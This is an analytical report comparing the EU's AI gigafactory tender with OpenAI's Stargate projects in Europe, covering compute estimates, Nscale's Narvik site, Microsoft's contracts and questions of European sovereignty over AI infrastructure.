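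EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026, nearly 18 months after von der Leyen's speech in Paris. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported criticism of the repeated delays and attributed the two-phase design to a shortage of funds. The official reasons for the delays are that the law letting EuroHPC support gigafactories came into force only on 20 January 2026, and that national budget procedures later held up bidding for medium-sized sites.

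EuroHPC JU (2026) first set a deadline of 12 November for all bids, then moved it to 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium-sized ones. Anyone who had already submitted a bid or saved a draft had to enter it again through a new link. As of 5 December, EuroHPC JU had named no bidders and selected no sites.

The EU wants the gigafactories operating by mid-2028, according to *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Stan, 2026), an article on the Romanian news site HotNews. The schedule was always tight, because winners have 18 months to set up, and even a site with a contract signed in January 2027 might not open until July 2028. Medium-sized sites can no longer sign that early. They could still meet the target by building faster than the rules require, as Crusoe did with its first two buildings, but the second phase will almost certainly miss it.

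Bidders need little experience compared with the size of the job. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of preliminary slides from June, would require experience of building one AI site of at least 5 megawatts in the past three years. A single Abilene building uses about 103 megawatts. EuroHPC may have had little choice if it wanted European companies to apply.

The Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe" (Quartz, 2026). The Commission has signed letters of intent with the chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the winning consortia access to hardware. The letters are not orders, and a consortium cannot use public purchase guarantees to finance an order until EuroHPC has selected it.

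### How large a gigafactory is beside Abilene

The following comparison is a rough calculation from published figures, not an estimate by Epoch AI or EuroHPC. Crusoe has disclosed 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips per building at Abilene, so the full site of eight buildings has 400,000. The site needs 1.2 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI converts between chips by their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI. By that measure, one of these Blackwells equals about 2.5 H100s, and the full site equals about 1.0 million.

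If the 100,000 chips that von der Leyen promised for each gigafactory were Blackwells, one site would need about 0.3 gigawatts and have the computing power of 250,000 H100s, a quarter of Abilene's. Seven sites would need about 2.1 gigawatts, compared with more than 9 gigawatts planned at Stargate's US sites.

The tender requires less computing power than von der Leyen described. She counted actual chips, but EuroHPC JU sets the full-scale minimum at 75,000 H100-equivalents for a medium-sized site and 100,000 for a large one. It derived these numbers from JUPITER, the most powerful AI factory, which has about 24,000. A large gigafactory could meet the requirement with 40,000 Blackwells and 0.12 gigawatts, a tenth of Abilene's power.

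| | H100-equivalents | Power at Abilene's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, all eight buildings | 1.0 million | 1.2 GW |
| Four gigafactories of 100,000 Blackwells (2025 plan) | 1.0 million | 1.2 GW |
| Seven gigafactories of 100,000 Blackwells | 1.75 million | 2.1 GW |
| Seven gigafactories at the tender's full-scale minimum | 600,000 | 0.7 GW |
| The same seven at their first-phase minimum | 220,000 | 0.3 GW |

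The number of sites has risen from four to seven, but the computing power the EU requires has fallen by about 40 per cent. The last row uses the first-phase minimums in the June slides, 25,000 H100-equivalents for a medium-sized site and 40,000 for a large one. If all seven sites opened in 2028 at these minimums, together they would have slightly less computing power than Abilene's first two buildings had in December 2025.

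Winners may well build more than the minimum, because EuroHPC gives credit for the number of chips in a bid. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, who has collected details of the planned bids, lists a French bid, AION, that aims for 288,000 H100-equivalents and 200 megawatts. A Spanish and Portuguese bid would start at 54 megawatts, with an option to grow to 179. Seven sites of AION's size would have about 2 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as Abilene but 11 per cent of what Stargate plans at its US sites.

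The effect of newer chips depends on whether a site has a fixed number of chips or a fixed amount of computing power. If a chip on sale in 2028 has the computing power of five H100s, a site with 100,000 of them would have 500,000 H100-equivalents, half as many as Abilene. A site that only has to reach the tender's minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need just 20,000 of the newer chips. Its computing power would stay the same, but it would use less electricity. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the New Mexico site, 100,000 H100-equivalents take about 34 megawatts of IT power, compared with 81 at Abilene.

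Stargate's later sites will also have newer chips, so comparing gigawatts overstates Europe's relative computing capacity. Seven gigafactories full of Blackwell chips would have 23 per cent of the power planned at Stargate's US sites but only 10 per cent of the computing capacity. Europe would need almost 180 large gigafactories built to the tender's minimum to match those sites.

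## Stargate projects in Europe and whether the two plans are rivals

OpenAI brought the Stargate name to Europe in July 2025 with a data centre planned near Narvik, a port in northern Norway, and added a British project that September. By the end of April 2026 it had given up leasing chips directly at Narvik and had paused the British project. Neither country is in the EU, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced a Stargate site in any member state.

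### The plan for Narvik

OpenAI's partners in Norway were Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out the chips in them, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a 230-megawatt site that might later grow by 290 megawatts, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale would design and build the site, and a joint venture split equally between Nscale and Aker would own it. OpenAI was to be a customer. It wrote that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", which does not confirm that it had signed a contract.

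The owners had also committed money to only a small part of the plan. According to Nscale (2025), they put about $1 billion towards a first phase of 20 megawatts, less than a tenth of the planned capacity. At least $250 million of this was equity, half from each owner. Later phases would follow "as customer contracts are secured", so the 100,000 chips depended on customers who had yet to sign. The partners used the EU's term "AI Gigafactory" for the site, and their chip target matched the number von der Leyen had promised for each gigafactory, but the project was private and outside the EU's programme.

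Narvik's main attraction is cheap electricity. Hydropower plants in the region produce more than local homes and factories use, and the power lines out of the area can carry only part of the surplus, so prices stay low. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) gives a price of 4 to 5 cents per unit, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe. If a unit is a kilowatt-hour, as is usual, paying 5 cents less would save a 230-megawatt site running at full power about $100 million a year. The cool climate also makes the chips easier to cool.

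### How Microsoft took OpenAI's place

Microsoft was the first to sign a contract for computing at Narvik. On 17 September 2025, Aker (2025) told the Oslo stock exchange that the five-year agreement was binding and worth about $6.2 billion, with deliveries in stages from 2026. A month later the joint venture was complete, and Aker (2025) described Microsoft's agreement as its anchor, "alongside the Stargate Norway project with OpenAI".

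The joint venture lasted less than a year. In March 2026 Aker agreed to exchange its half for more shares in Nscale and to invest another $350 million in cash. Aker (2026) expected this to make it Nscale's largest shareholder, with 27.3 per cent of the share capital. Nscale would then own the Narvik project alone.

OpenAI had wanted about half of the site's capacity but never agreed on terms with Nscale, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). On 14 April 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would instead take more than 30,000 additional Nvidia Rubin chips, for delivery in 2027. Rubin chips are a generation newer than the Blackwell chips at Abilene. OpenAI responded that it was still "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would get computing power there through Microsoft.

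This arrangement makes financial sense for OpenAI, which had already promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Renting the chips from Microsoft counts towards that commitment, whereas a lease from Nscale would have been an additional obligation. But OpenAI gives up some control, because Microsoft now holds the contract for the chips.

Some Norwegian reports still call OpenAI a customer at Narvik. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, did so in September, the same month that The Next Web (2026) named Microsoft. OpenAI is a customer only indirectly: Microsoft rents from Nscale, and OpenAI expects to rent from Microsoft. OpenAI's statement gave no quantity or date. The site's original name seems to have gone too, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*

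### Narvik at the end of 2026

Construction is under way at the site. The construction company HENT signed a contract for a 25-megawatt building in June 2026, and in September its owner, Sentia (2026), announced a contract for two more totaling 75 megawatts. Fenstad reports that HENT plans to finish in 2027. The three buildings would provide 100 of the 230 megawatts announced in 2025.

The financing also covers only part of the campus so far. In May Nscale (2026) announced loans of $790 million from a group of lenders that includes Eksfin, Norway's state export finance agency. The lenders could provide the same amount again for another 115 megawatts but have not committed to doing so. That is half of the campus's 230 megawatts, so the committed loans are probably for the other half.

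Nscale originally planned to complete the campus by the end of 2026. A spokesperson told National Technology News that Nscale and Microsoft had chosen the delay together so that they could install the more powerful Rubin chips (*Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*). That is plausible, since Microsoft did order Rubin chips, but the explanation is also convenient for Nscale, which has late projects elsewhere.

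Epoch AI projects that two buildings will be running by 31 December 2026, although its satellite images from July show none in operation and cooling equipment apparently complete at one. The Norwegian reports and Nscale's delivery date for the additional Rubins make 2027 more likely. Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings will have 265,000 H100-equivalents, over two and a half times what the EU tender requires of a large gigafactory. If they open in 2027, Europe will have a gigafactory-sized site, used mainly by Microsoft, before the EU's programme is due to deliver one.

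Nscale, which filed for a New York share listing in September, has signed far more contracts than it has begun to serve. About 25,000 of the 461,000 chips in its contracts, or 5 per cent, were active on 31 August, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). By mid-November, active contracts were worth about $6.4 billion out of $105.8 billion, according to Dina's *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (2026).

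These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how Narvik is doing. A low share is also normal for a company whose largest sites have yet to open. But Nscale still has to pay for those sites. Its debt rose from $79 million at the end of 2025 to $5.5 billion nine months later, and it warned investors that it would need more capital.

### Trouble at Nscale's other sites

Most of the bad news about Nscale in autumn 2026 concerned sites other than Narvik, but some of it involved Microsoft or Norway, so the sites are easy to confuse.

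| Nscale site | Main customer | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | Microsoft | under construction, due in 2027 |
| Glomfjord, Norway | ByteDance | about six months late |
| Loughton, England | Microsoft, until October | delayed, customer withdrew |
| Sines, Portugal | Microsoft | expansion due from late 2027 |
| Monarch, West Virginia | Anthropic | due to start in late 2027 |

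Cooling leaks, local rules and construction problems delayed Glomfjord, which Nscale is developing for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Røise (2026) reports in *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* that Microsoft withdrew as the main customer at Loughton, in Essex, after repeated delays. Nscale had earlier failed to apply for planning permission there until The Guardian asked about it.

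In November Microsoft also declined an option to more than double the size of another Nscale contract, as Seglsten (2026) reported in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*. Declining the option left the existing contract in force and did not cancel the chips Microsoft had already ordered at Narvik, whichever site the option concerned.

### Stargate UK

The British project was smaller. OpenAI planned to use up to 8,000 Nvidia chips from Nscale at first, and perhaps 31,000 in the long term. On 9 April 2026, less than a week before Microsoft's new deal at Narvik, OpenAI paused the project and blamed high energy costs and the regulatory environment. It said it would resume work under the right conditions. Google will reportedly rent the capacity that OpenAI left open in London.

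High energy prices are a problem for British data centres, but they can't explain why OpenAI also failed to agree a lease in Norway, where power is cheap. Network World's *OpenAI pulls out of a second Stargate data center deal* (2026) reports another explanation, that OpenAI was controlling its expenses before a possible share listing. The company had already cut its spending outlook in February. Controlling expenses fits both cases better, but OpenAI was cutting selectively, since it leased the very large Ohio campus that August.

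Nscale's record may also have mattered, since both projects relied on the company and it was late elsewhere. But Microsoft and, reportedly, Google were willing to take the capacity, so they evidently thought Nscale could deliver. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI wanted fewer new obligations outside the United States and could get European computing power through Microsoft when it needed it. British energy prices and rules would have given it another reason to save money there.

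### Funders and suppliers in common

Calling InvestAI and Stargate rivals suggests that they have different investors, suppliers and customers, and that one's success would hurt the other.

Public funding for the two plans is separate, but some of the private money behind AI computing in Europe and America comes from the same investors. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that helped to found Stargate, is also backing a campus near Paris with the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and Mistral. In May 2025 the partners announced plans for a site of up to 1.4 gigawatts. MGX is therefore investing both in computing for OpenAI and in a project with Mistral, OpenAI's main European competitor. However, the campus is part of Macron's French package, and MGX is not known to have invested in an EU gigafactory, so these investments don't show that it is funding both plans.

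The suppliers overlap much more. Nvidia, a technology partner in Stargate, has also signed one of the Commission's letters of intent on chips for gigafactories, and the other two signatories are American too. No European company can supply comparable chips in such numbers, so a gigafactory will reduce Europe's dependence on American data centres but not on American hardware.

The gigafactories are unlikely to take many chips from Stargate. If all seven were built to the tender's minimum, together they would have about 3 per cent of the computing power that Stargate plans at its US sites. Europe is more exposed to a chip shortage than OpenAI is, because Europe's orders are smaller and later. It is also exposed to changes in American policy. The Trump administration dropped the Biden-era chip rule that would have favoured only some EU states, but a future US government could write another.

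### Who may use a gigafactory

In July 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it had submitted expressions of interest to join gigafactory consortia, even though the two plans were supposed to differ most clearly in their customers, with Stargate serving OpenAI and gigafactories serving European companies and researchers. OpenAI evidently saw the EU's programme as a business opportunity. An expression of interest is not a bid, however, and EuroHPC has named no bidders, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is still involved.

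The tender rules allow large foreign cloud companies to act as anchor customers alongside the public buyers. Part of these companies' use falls outside the tender's sovereignty conditions, which are meant to keep the sites under European control. Open Future criticised this reliance on foreign demand. Europe would be spending public money to depend less on American cloud companies while its new sites depended on those same companies for income.

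According to the tender, a big customer provides early revenue, and the consortium must have a plan to diversify its customers later. The financial case for starting with a big customer is strong, because the EU's purchase guarantee covers only part of a site's costs and a bank will lend more readily against a contract with Microsoft than against the hope that hundreds of start-ups will sign up.

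The weakness is the timing. If a foreign company rents most of a site for the first three or four years of the chips' five-year life, European users will get most of the capacity only when the chips are old. A diversification plan would protect them better if it reserved a fixed amount of the newest capacity for them from the first day.

Narvik is outside the EU's rules, but it shows how quickly a site's purpose can change. In 2025 the partners promised priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, with surplus capacity for users across Britain and northern Europe. Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, called Narvik a "launchpad for Europe's sovereign cloud" in the announcement of the first Microsoft contract. Nscale did not repeat the 2025 promise when it announced Microsoft's extra chips in April 2026.

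Eriksen's claim is reasonable if "sovereign" means that the building, the power and much of the ownership are European. It is much weaker if the word means that Europeans decide who uses the chips, or that foreign governments have no power over the data. American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. At the EU's gigafactories, public officials would be able to block some foreign access, but the Narvik partners never announced such a safeguard.

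### Where the aims conflict

InvestAI can succeed alongside Stargate, and OpenAI has reasons to want more data centres in Europe, whoever builds them. Sam Altman said in the Narvik announcement that "Europe needs more compute", and OpenAI could rent some from a well-run gigafactory.

The two plans conflict over who controls the models and earns money from them. Stargate's founders wanted to secure American leadership in AI, while von der Leyen wanted European companies to train their own models. A hospital or bank that buys OpenAI's service has less need for a European one, even if OpenAI runs it on chips in Norway. Stargate could therefore weaken the case for gigafactories by winning European customers, even without a site in the EU.

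Developers may also compete for electricity. Nscale wants to build another Norwegian site of up to one gigawatt, at Helgeland. *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) reports that the grid connection queue is so full that other applicants would have to drop out first. Inside the EU, Nscale plans to install more than 66,000 Rubin chips for Microsoft at Sines, starting in late 2027 (Nscale, 2026). A gigafactory consortium that wins its contract in 2027 will need power, builders and chips at the same time as private projects like this one.
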